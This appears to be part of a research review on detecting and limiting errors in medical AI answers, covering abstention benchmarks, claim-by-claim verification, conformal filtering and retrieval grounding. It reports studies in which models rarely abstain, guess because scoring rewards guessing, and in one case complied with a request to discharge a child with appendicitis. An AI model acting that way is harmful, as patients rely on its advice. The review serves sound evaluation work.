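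Wang and colleagues designed ProbeGuard for such cases. They added it to an existing question-answering system that samples eight answers with explanations. If the answers differ, the system looks up medical documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds, until all eight agree. ProbeGuard reads the system's log and, when the answers differ at first, tracks how the votes change from round to round. Slow agreement is a warning sign, as the error rate rose from 13.4% when all eight agreed at once to 58.2% when agreement took four rounds.

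A vote that is unanimous from the start has no such history, so ProbeGuard compares the explanations behind the answers. The method assumes that samples based on real knowledge will cite the same mechanism, while samples that share a mistake will give different justifications. A fixed rule extracts the concluding sentences of each explanation. A language-inference model then estimates, for each of the 28 pairs of conclusions, how strongly each one implies the other. ProbeGuard takes the lower of the two estimates for each pair and averages them across all pairs. On the unanimous MedQA questions, this score had an AUROC of only 0.587.

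ProbeGuard also tests the majority answer by searching for evidence against it. The model writes two to four search queries, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers eight more times with these documents in its context, under an instruction not to change its answer unless the evidence warrants it. On MedQA, the majority answer changed in 14.0% of the cases where it was originally wrong and 4.2% of those where it was right.

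That ratio overstates the benefit because right votes far outnumber wrong ones. The majority moved on 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Abstaining in all of those cases would lower the error rate among the system's unanimous answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%. ProbeGuard does better by combining the share of the eight new answers that stay the same with the score for the explanations, which gave an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous questions. Adding the average token log-probability raised it to 0.730, which is surprising because wrong answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than right ones on the full benchmark.

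Control experiments suggest that the documents themselves change the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues told the model to reconsider without giving it any documents, none of the 746 majority votes changed. Irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong votes. The real counter-evidence with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of the wrong votes and 3.6% of the right ones.

ProbeGuard sets its thresholds by applying the Learn then Test procedure separately to questions with unanimous first rounds and questions with contested ones. With an error limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, or about a third of the whole benchmark, and got 9.0% of its answers wrong. Adding labelled questions of the same kind raised the share of unanimous questions answered to 89%. It also made a 10% limit attainable, though ProbeGuard answered only 22% of the unanimous questions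 at that limit.

Over the full set of MedQA questions, ProbeGuard's AUROC was only slightly higher than that of plain answer entropy (0.696 against 0.681), and on MMLU-Pro medicine the two were practically equal. Wang and colleagues emphasize the comparison with the final vote, which scored 0.512, but this is a weak baseline because the system stops as soon as the votes are unanimous. ProbeGuard is mainly useful on those unanimous questions, where votes give no information. The challenge added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds needed to generate the answers.

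All three models in the study had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and every question was multiple choice. The rate of wrong unanimous votes varied even among these models, and was 6.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model. Larger models would probably make fewer such errors, but counter-evidence might also be less likely to correct the errors that remain. An error limit of 15% is also far too lax for renewing an anticoagulant.

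### Offering models a way to abstain

Developers can use scores like these to decide when a system should abstain. A model can also abstain by itself if it has that option. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called MedAbstain, which uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students and doctors. Each question comes in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. The models tested included open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of each.

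Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by building conformal prediction sets, designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time, and counting the options in each. Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing the key fact did. Larger models, worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step made little difference. GPT-4.1 was an exception in some settings, where its accuracy and set size rose together.

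The sets may have grown partly because each question had one more option to include. Human annotators provided a more direct check. They judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The Qwen model under test abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. The basic prompt probably discouraged abstention, because it stated that one option was correct and asked the model to do its best to select it.

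The wording of the abstention option matters too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on three medical datasets, replacing the right answer with different ways to abstain. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20%. Including "I don't know" among the options increased the number of wrong picks. Developers who follow MedAbstain's advice to offer an explicit abstention option therefore have to test its exact wording.

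Guo and colleagues also compared how often a model picks the right answer when it is among the options with how often the model abstains when it is not. The gap between the two rates generally widened with model size. Larger models picked the right answer more often, but their rate of abstaining when every option was wrong did not keep pace.

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the right answer and adds the option "I abstain". The prompt presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the benchmark hid the question and showed only the options. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain that last result, because no amount of knowledge can justify answering a question the model hasn't seen.

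### Results on newer models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) ran a similar test on five commercial and open models. Half of the 500 MedQA questions had no right option. One prompt allowed the models to abstain, and a second encouraged them to abstain when in doubt. The study also used 191 requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice. The table gives the share of cases in which each model answered when it should not have.

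| Model | MedQA, right option removed | Same, with safety prompt | Provocative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% |

The safety prompt helped every model. It lowered accuracy on questions that had a right answer by only about one percentage point for four of the five models, but by more for Grok 3, which improved most. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the provocative requests, so a model's performance on one kind of test doesn't reliably predict its performance on the other.

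One of the provocative requests described a five-year-old with fever and clear signs of appendicitis, then asked for notes to discharge the child with oral antibiotics. Four of the five models complied, and some of them named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A confidence score on the diagnosis would not have helped, because the diagnosis was right and the mistake was following the discharge plan.

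Handler and colleagues also tested models on 861 more ordinary health questions and had other language models judge the replies. When a question lacked important context but sounded harmless, the models answered prematurely 73% to 96% of the time. When the missing context came with signs of urgency, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. Danger signs in the text seem to make models more cautious than missing facts do. The apixaban request also lacks context but sounds harmless.

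More recent models have not solved the problem. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test that gives models groups of questions that share a pool of answers, with some correct answers missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eleven models, but on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM it answered 54% of the questions whose correct answer was missing.

Newer models seem good at noticing serious cases. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) reports on 20 models that read intake summaries for 900 synthetic patients and could flag one condition as concerning. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of the serious cases and raised a false alarm on 27.7% of the benign ones. GPT-6.1 Sol had similar rates, 2.0% and 29.2%. The older GPT-5.2 also missed 2.0% but raised false alarms on 40.4%, so the newer models improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Cortico, which builds clinical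 software, left out cases that the summary alone could not settle. A model should abstain on those cases, and the low miss rates don't cover them.

A model's abstentions are somewhat informative. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues) found that abstentions by GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on medical multiple-choice questions were associated with lower confidence. In most of these tests, however, models abstain too rarely.

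### Final diagnoses and differential diagnoses

Exam questions hide another weakness because they usually supply all the facts at once. Doctors start with a few facts and a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain them, and narrow the list as results come in. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in this order on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The researchers ran every case three times, without turning on optional reasoning settings.

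Final diagnosis was the models' strongest stage. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's announcement of the study, puts every model's success there above 90%. On the differential, the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly often exceeded 80%. (The announcement turns this into a failure rate above 80% for all models, which is stronger than the wording of the published paper.)

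The 80% failure rate reflects strict scoring. A model got full credit only if it listed every correct condition and no incorrect one, so a list with one omission failed just as a useless list did. Average accuracy over all stages was between 81% and 90%. In a statistical model that adjusted for question difficulty, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on questions about the differential than on those about the final diagnosis. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 80% failure and 90% success.

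Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to preserve uncertainty, with models settling on a single answer too early. This seems plausible and agrees with the results on questions that lack context. But a model with the opposite fault, listing too many conditions, would fail under the same rule. Telling the two apart would require counting omissions and additions separately. The study also did not measure the models' confidence, so it can't show whether they were least sure where they did worst.

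### Why models answer anyway

In an influential 2025 explanation, summarised in *No One Size Fits All* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argued that language models make things up because the usual ways of training and evaluating them reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For example, on a question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a mark on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. A developer who selects models by such scores will end up with models that guess. Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer would reduce the average score of a blind guess to zero.

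If the problem lies in the scoring, telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers might help. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) tested this on 1,118 mathematics questions with the right option removed. The prompts offered 4 points for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. To maximise its score, a model should answer only when it is more than 11% sure under the smallest penalty, or more than 33% sure under the largest.

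The size of the penalty made almost no difference. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had reliably solved before the removal, it picked a wrong option 10.2%, 9.1% and 9.9% of the time as the penalty rose. A plain instruction to abstain if no option was valid helped much more, cutting that model's wrong picks from 31.2% to 9.1% with the penalty fixed at 1 point. Even so, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 11.6% of all questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 20.7%.

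These results are compatible with the explanation by Kalai and colleagues, since a sentence in a prompt may not override a habit learned over a long training run. They are evidence against the idea that a hospital can set a model's caution by describing the penalty for errors to it. Chow's rule has to be applied outside the model, to a score that someone has checked against labelled cases. Alternatively, the response may have been flat because the remaining wrong picks were confident errors, which a penalty of this size would not change. Kim and Jung's test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

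Changing the reward during training affects a model's behaviour, but not always for the better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a Granite model trained to abstain. Asked what a vaccine vial monitor (a heat-sensitive label) indicates, the model chose "I Don't Know" because the question lacked context. The paper counts this as a success, but the answer key included a correct option, so it could equally be called a missed answer. Anyone training a model to abstain needs to count such cases as well as the errors avoided.

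Training models to reason, however, may make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found this effect with AbstentionBench, their 2025 benchmark of questions that models should decline to answer. Later medical results support this only in part. Machcha and colleagues switched the "thinking" mode of Qwen models on and off, and abstention was slightly but consistently lower with it on. Guo and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, and abstention rose by 8.5 percentage points on one dataset and 2.4 on another. Both experiments changed how a finished model was used rather than comparing models with and without reasoning training. Differences between developers may matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 are both reasoning models, but Gemini answered 55% of the MedQA questions that had no right option, while DeepSeek answered 78%.

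## Splitting an answer into claims and verifying each one

Developers can check an answer more precisely by splitting it into claims, which are statements small enough for a verifier to test separately against evidence. The verifier can be a rule, a model or a person. Testing each claim can show which part of the answer is doubtful, which a confidence score for the whole answer does not.

### How small error rates add up

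Suppose an answer contains twenty claims, each claim has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent. About 67% of such answers (0.98²⁰) contain no false claims. If a verifier removes 80% of false claims, the chance that a given claim is false and still in the answer falls from 2% to 0.4%, and about 92% of answers (0.996²⁰) contain no false claims.

Errors in real answers are rarely independent. A model that is wrong about why a patient takes a drug will probably also be wrong about the dose, the monitoring and the length of treatment. Suppose 2% of claims are still false, but false claims always occur in groups of four. Then only 10% of answers contain a false claim. If the verifier catches each false claim independently, it misses at least one of the four 59% of the time, and about 6% of answers remain faulty. If it catches or misses all four together, only 2% of answers remain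 faulty, but each contains four false claims that appear to confirm one another.

Verifiers also flag some true claims. A verifier that wrongly flags 4% of true claims would raise about 0.8 false alarms per twenty-claim answer and catch about 0.3 false claims, so roughly seven in ten of its flags would be mistaken.

### From draft to checked answer

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Extract claims that make sense alone. "Take it twice a day" becomes "Apixaban should be taken twice a day."
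2. Find evidence for each claim, in the patient's record or in a trusted medical source.
3. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by that evidence.
4. Keep the supported claims, revise or drop the others, and escalate any open question on which the decision depends.

Suppose the 74-year-old woman who wants her apixaban renewed has told the service about her ibuprofen. The service drafts this reply: "You take apixaban 5 mg twice a day, and your kidney test is up to date. Ibuprofen raises your risk of bleeding, but you only take it occasionally. Stay on the same dose unless you weigh 60 kg or less and your creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL or more."

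| Extracted claim | Evidence | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Pharmacy record | Supported | Keep |
| Her kidney test is up to date | Last result is fourteen months old | Contradicted | Revise |
| Ibuprofen raises her risk of bleeding | Drug label | Supported | Keep |
| She takes ibuprofen only occasionally | None | Not addressed | Escalate |
| She should stay on 5 mg twice a day | Standard dose on the drug label | Supported | Keep |

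The last row is a mistake. The draft made the dose depend on her weight and creatinine, but the extraction step dropped that condition. The remaining claim is true of most patients with atrial fibrillation, and the label seems to support it, but it is wrong for this woman if she weighs 58 kg and her kidney function has worsened since her last test.

Rules for splitting can prevent some of these errors. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), which evaluates a model for checking radiology reports, prompts a language model to copy words such as "no", "possible" and "cannot exclude" exactly. The prompt also requires each claim to keep its own details, including the side of the body, severity, size and any comparison with an earlier scan. A prompt for medication advice would also need to preserve "if", "unless" and time limits.

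Splitting can also produce nonsense. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan could never show. The splitter can also leave out claims, which the verifier then cannot check. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models varied widely at splitting clinical notes, with Llama-3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini.

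### Rules, models and clinicians as verifiers

A fixed rule can compare the date of the last creatinine test with today's date. It gives the same result every time, but it covers only what a developer thought of in advance. *DOSSIER* describes a more flexible design in which a language model turns a claim into a database query, and the returned rows serve as evidence. A clinician can inspect those rows, but the model may have written the wrong query.

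Rules also work poorly on everyday language. Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026), who describe a patient simulator called *VeriSim*, note that a word-matching rule would reject "I take my blood pressure pill" even if the patient's record listed such a drug under its proper name. An unconstrained language model would make the opposite mistake and accept "I take my diabetes pill" from a patient without diabetes. Their verifier therefore gives the language model structured facts about each drug, such as its class and the conditions it treats.

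Entailment models are smaller networks that predict whether one text implies another. A hospital can run them on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested local entailment models in *CARE*, a system that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries. These models had to flag more sentences than GPT-5-mini to meet the same error limit.

A large language model can quickly weigh several passages at once. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, reports a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds to rate each clinical summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. The model's ratings agreed closely with the experts'.

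Clinicians can judge both whether a claim is true and whether it matters, but their time is limited. In the VeriFact study, they spent 1,618 hours making about 40,000 judgements, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, checking an answer with twenty claims would take nearly 50 minutes, so a practical system can send clinicians only the claims that faster verifiers can't settle.

### Errors that the generator and verifier share

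Many systems use the same language model to write the text and to check it. In VeriFact, one Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged each one. As with stated confidence, the same error can then lead the model to make a false claim and to approve it.

An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose three quarters of false claims are slips, such as a misread date, and the verifier catches 95% of them. The other quarter are misconceptions that the verifier shares with the generator, and it catches 35% of those. Its overall detection rate is 80%, as in the opening example, but about four in five of the errors it misses are misconceptions. The rate would also fall if a better generator made fewer slips, because the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

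Giving the verifier its own evidence helps because it can then check claims without relying on what the model learned in training or on the passages used to write the draft. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres et al., 2026) found that a new search for each claim caught more false claims, with fewer false alarms, than reusing the passages behind the model's answer. Using a different model as the verifier may also help, but two models trained on much the same text can make the same errors.

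### Checking text against a patient's record

VeriFact compares generated text with the patient's own notes. It splits both into single statements, retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes for each claim in the generated text, and has the Llama model choose a label. "Not supported" covers claims the notes contradict or only partly support, and "not addressed" covers claims the notes don't mention. In one summary, VeriFact rejected the claim that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The notes showed that the intubation was for a procedure.

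Chung and colleagues tested the system on two accounts of a hospital stay for each of 100 patients, one written by a doctor and one by the model. Three clinicians labelled every statement, and the majority label became the reference answer. Extra reviewers settled three-way splits. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), contains 13,070 statements. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the version of the study published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025 found that VeriFact agreed with the reference answers on up to 93.2% of statements. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

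This comparison makes VeriFact look better than it is, because a majority vote averages out individual mistakes. A single clinician would also agree with the majority more often than with a colleague. The two percentages may also refer to different units. In the preprint, VeriFact's best result (92.7%) was for whole sentences, while the clinicians' 88.5% was for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, which is about as good as one clinician and still impressive for an automated check.

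The clinicians' reference labels are also least reliable for statements that may be unsupported, which are the ones that matter most. When at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. This is roughly the rate expected when two clinicians agree and the third differs, so clinicians seldom agreed that a statement was unsupported. Overall agreement was high mostly because all three accepted many of the statements.

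VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own accounts, with about 79% agreement even after Chung and colleagues merged the two negative labels. The doctors had drawn on bedside conversations and notes from other wards that were missing from the dataset. If a clinician corrects an AI draft from memory, the system may therefore flag the correction.

### Sending doubtful claims back

Some systems try to repair a claim before they involve a person. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) searches the clinic notes of adults under 50 for six symptoms that can signal colorectal cancer and for a family history of the disease. A language model answers yes or no for each finding and quotes the note as evidence. Text-matching measures check that the quotation comes from the note, and a language model checks that it supports the finding. If either check fails, a refiner rereads the note and proposes a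 correction, up to five times.

The test covered 4,033 labels that one clinician had assigned to 578 notes from a Dallas health system. Precision, the share of reported findings that were really present, rose from 76.4% to 84.9%. Recall (sensitivity) stayed at about 70%. The verifier sent back 367 claims, and in 222 of them the evidence failed the clinical check. At most 67 had a weak, missing or invented quotation. In one case, the model quoted a real sentence about rectal bleeding as evidence of abdominal pain, an error that would have passed a check of only whether the quotation was genuine.

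VERGE escalated 61 claims, or 1.5%, nearly all because the label kept switching. Judging from its precision and recall, about 300 final labels were wrong, so even if every escalated claim was an error, some 235 errors went through without review. Another 226 claims left the loop because the refiner returned the same label after the verifier had flagged it. A system that fails closed, meaning that it escalates by default when a check fails, would send those to a clinician too, raising the share to 7.1%. Of the 133 labels that changed, 98 became right and 35 became wrong.

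Vladika and colleagues used a similar loop for long answers to medical questions. GPT-4o writes an answer, splits it into claims (a median of seven), checks each against guideline passages, rewrites the false ones up to three times and revises the answer. The loop caught 78% of false claims on the 50 questions used to tune the prompts, but only 46% to 52% on three other sets. If the verifier in the opening example caught only half of the false claims, 82% of answers would contain no false claims, instead of 92%.

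The gains were largest on 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer meetings, where half of the answers improved and 7.5% got worse, although a single rater judged the changes. In the same cases, 17% of the true claims that the system wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

### Filtering claims to meet an error limit

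Deleting doubtful claims is simpler than repairing them, and conformal prediction can set how strict the filter should be. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. A developer collects past answers, has people label every claim as true or false, and gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it recurs in five other answers to the same question. For each past answer, the developer records the highest score of any false claim, because a filter has to delete every claim with that score or lower to remove all the errors.

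With 100 past answers and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 91st smallest of these scores. The system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below it. Averaged over similar questions, the chance that an answer keeps any false claim is then at most 10%.

The filter also removes true claims that have low scores. If an answer's claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and only the one at 0.6 is false, any cutoff that removes it also removes the true claim at 0.4. In a test on 50 biographies written by GPT-4, the share of biographies with no false claims rose from about a quarter to 80%, but the filter removed about half of all claims.

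The losses were greater on medical questions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtering claims to meet a 90% guarantee left only 24% of them with the recurrence score and 39% with a better score learned from four signals. They also let the guarantee vary so that most answers would keep at least 70% of their claims. For a question about shingles vaccination, the guarantee fell to 63%. That is probably too weak for dosing advice, because it allows a false claim in more than a third of such answers.

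*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the approach to medical answers but controls the share of false claims among those the system keeps. This target suits long answers better because one minor error no longer makes the whole answer a failure. However, the share is harder to control, since deleting a true claim raises it.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the original guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many claims survive and how many answers keep at least one. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports these figures for GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions. At a 95% target, the filter kept 11% to 43% of claims, depending on the model and dataset, and only 17% to 60% of questions got any answer. Of the non-empty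 answers, 89% to 96% were fully supported, so the rate among answers people would see was sometimes below the target.

Deletion can also make advice more dangerous. If a filter removes "stop taking ibuprofen" from the apixaban answer and keeps "renew at 5 mg twice a day", no false claim remains, but the patient has lost the warning.

### Errors of omission

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* distinguishes errors of commission, where a text contradicts its source or invents something, from errors of omission, where it leaves out something clinically vital. Checking the claims in an answer can find only errors of commission, so an apixaban answer that never mentions the overdue kidney test could pass every check. Bedi and colleagues collected omission rates from earlier studies, which range from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters.

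To find omissions, a system has to start from the source and check whether the answer covers it. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) uses conformal prediction to control how much important content a summary keeps. CARE scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then shows clinicians the sentences that seem important but missing. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds for both scores together with the Learn then Test procedure, so that on average no more than 15% of true omissions would go unflagged. In tests on five kinds of document, between 2% and 10% went unflagged.

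CARE flagged about two sentences to read per chest X-ray report but 236 per set of hospital discharge notes, or two thirds of the text. The model that labelled the calibration data had marked 61% of the sentences in those notes as important omissions. This standard seems too broad, because a summary a tenth as long as its source has to leave out most sentences.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of omissions without CARE's flags and 60.3% with them, and reviews with flags took no longer. Bedi and colleagues emphasize the 79.0% figure for "assisted" coverage, which appears to include omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician didn't report.

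A model can also criticise and revise its whole answer, a method called self-refine. Vladika and colleagues compared this with their claim checks on a benchmark that scores answers against lists of guideline criteria. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 28.3 with self-refine but only to 26.5 with claim checks, perhaps because a general critique can add missing points. Claim checks worked better for two smaller models, so this can't be the whole explanation.

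A fixed list of questions turns some omissions into claims that a verifier can test. VERGE must answer yes or no for all seven findings, so a missed symptom appears as a "no", and the verifier searches the note for evidence against it. The verifier sent back 189 claims for this reason, but recall did not improve. Hooman and colleagues also rechecked 571 "no" answers that the model had been uncertain about, of which 53 were wrong. The recheck corrected 5 of the 53 but added 35 false findings.

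A renewal service could use a similar list. Every answer would have to cover kidney function, bleeding, other medicines and the number of tablets left, and the service would escalate the request if any entry were blank. The patient would have to supply the entry on other medicines, so that it includes those bought without a prescription, such as ibuprofen from a supermarket.

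## Grounding answers in retrieved evidence

Retrieval grounding means fetching documents or patient records and requiring the answer to rest on them. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of texts and gives the results to a language model along with the question. The model can then use a guideline published after its training ended, and a clinician can check a recommendation against the passage it is based on. The system can also abstain when the evidence is inadequate, even if the model is confident.

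### From question to cited answer

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, surveyed 35 medical studies of this technique and built a typical system, which works in five steps:

1. The system uses the question as a search query. Some systems have a model rewrite it first.
2. A program called a retriever converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of stored passages. The collection held 23.9 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as well as textbooks, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines.
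3. The retriever ranks the passages by similarity to the query and keeps the top 16.
4. The language model reads the question and the 16 passages and writes an answer.
5. The model cites a source for each statement that needs one.

A passage can resemble the query without being useful. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the open model Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

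A collection like this one holds general medical knowledge. Patient facts, such as laboratory values and medication lists, are in the patient's record, which the system has to search separately. The system needs both sources to handle the apixaban renewal.

| Question | General knowledge | Patient fact |
|---|---|---|
| Is 5 mg twice a day the right dose? | The label's three conditions for halving the dose | Her age, weight and latest creatinine |
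| Is a kidney test due? | Guidance that calls for one at least once a year | The date of her last test |
| Does the ibuprofen matter? | The label's warning about bleeding | How much she takes and how often |

A search of the label alone could return exactly the right passage on dosing and still leave her dose undecided.

### What to do when retrieval fails

Retrieval can fail in at least four ways, which call for different responses.

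| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant is found | The search returns only passages about other anticoagulants | Search again with new wording, then abstain |
| The evidence is insufficient | The system has the dosing rules but no recent creatinine | Search the record for a newer test, then escalate |
| Sources conflict or are out of date | The label and the *Practical Recommendations* table differ on severely reduced kidney function | Escalate, unless a rule already sets which source takes priority |
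| The model ignores or overstates the evidence | The answer gives 5 mg for everyone under 80 | Rewrite the answer from the same passages, and escalate if it fails a second check |

Searching again helps only if the missing text is in a source the system can search. It can't settle a disagreement between two authorities, and if the model already has the right passages, it only adds text the model could misread. Abstaining without escalating is acceptable when a question is outside the service's scope, but not when a patient is about to run out of an anticoagulant.

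Outdated sources are hard to notice because an old guideline can be relevant, clear and complete. The system needs a date for every document and a rule for retiring old ones.

### Tests of sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question. The text is sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The test requires no answer key, so a system can run it on a live question before answering. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult examples labelled by people. However, the test doesn't check whether the supported answer is true, so an outdated guideline can pass.

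Retrieved text made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval made more questions answerable. However, when the retrieved text didn't contain enough information to answer, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

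Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard correct answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For example, if a model gets 51 of 60 questions right with sufficient context and 18 of 40 right without it, abstaining on those 40 would raise its accuracy on the questions it answers from 69% to 85% but lose 18 correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's confidence. This increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%, although it brought no improvement for one model on one dataset.

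The argument for answering without sufficient evidence is weaker in a clinic than for these general-knowledge questions, because a model may have learned an actor's roles in training but can't have learned this woman's creatinine. When a needed patient fact is missing, the system should therefore withhold the decision, however confident the model is. The test would still miss the supermarket ibuprofen unless the question explicitly asked about medicines bought without a prescription.

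### Searching a graph of guidelines

*KnowGuard*, a system by Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025), repeats its search as a consultation goes on. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link two medical terms, such as a class of HIV drugs and acute pancreatitis. The graph contains about 22,000 terms and more than 100,000 links, drawn from over 300 World Health Organization guidelines.

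Each test consultation starts with a simulated patient's age, sex and main complaint. In every round, GPT-4 either gives a diagnosis or asks another question. After each reply, KnowGuard gathers facts connected to those it already holds, runs a new search, and scores each candidate fact:

priority = (0.2 × similarity + 0.6 × relevance + 0.35 × connectedness) × population weight

Similarity measures how close a fact's embedding is to that of the patient's reply. A language model rates the fact's relevance, and connectedness measures how often the fact's terms have already come up. The population weight is 1.15 for facts about the patient's own group, such as adolescents, and 1 for other facts. The system averages new priorities with old ones, so earlier evidence gradually loses influence. GPT-4 then reads the top-ranked facts and decides whether it has enough evidence for a diagnosis.

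The table compares KnowGuard with the most accurate competing method, which asks the model whether it is ready to answer. Both methods used written reasoning and repeated sampling.

| Benchmark | KnowGuard: accuracy | Average rounds | Direct question: accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA | 73.2% | 5.3 | 64.6% | 13.8 |
| MedQA | 74.1% | 5.4 | 72.9% | 13.0 |
| CRAFT-MD | 72.0% | 6.5 | 70.0% | 12.2 |

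The shorter consultations are a bigger gain than the extra accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. The structure of the evidence also seems to matter. On MedQA, adding text passages alone left accuracy almost unchanged (64.8% against 64.2%), while adding graph facts raised it to 70.7%. In a simpler setup, a method that retrieved whole documents made its diagnosis after only two or three rounds and was right less than 60% of the time. Joren and colleagues likewise found that extra text can make a model answer too readily.

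Dang and colleagues call each further question an abstention, but KnowGuard never passes a case to a clinician. More than a quarter of its diagnoses were wrong, and the team tested only GPT-4, which is now an old model. The final decision to stop asking questions still depends on the language model's own judgement.

### Recognising questions outside the collection

Some questions are outside the scope of the collection. If someone asks a service built on pregnancy guidelines about high blood pressure in a non-pregnant adult, the search may return passages that look relevant but apply to pregnant patients. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for such questions in women's health.

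A small neural network takes the question's embedding and outputs a single number, called the question's energy. Training lowers the energy of questions based on the guidelines and raises the energy of other questions. The system passes low-energy questions to the language model. If a question's energy is above a threshold, the system abstains or escalates before the model writes anything.

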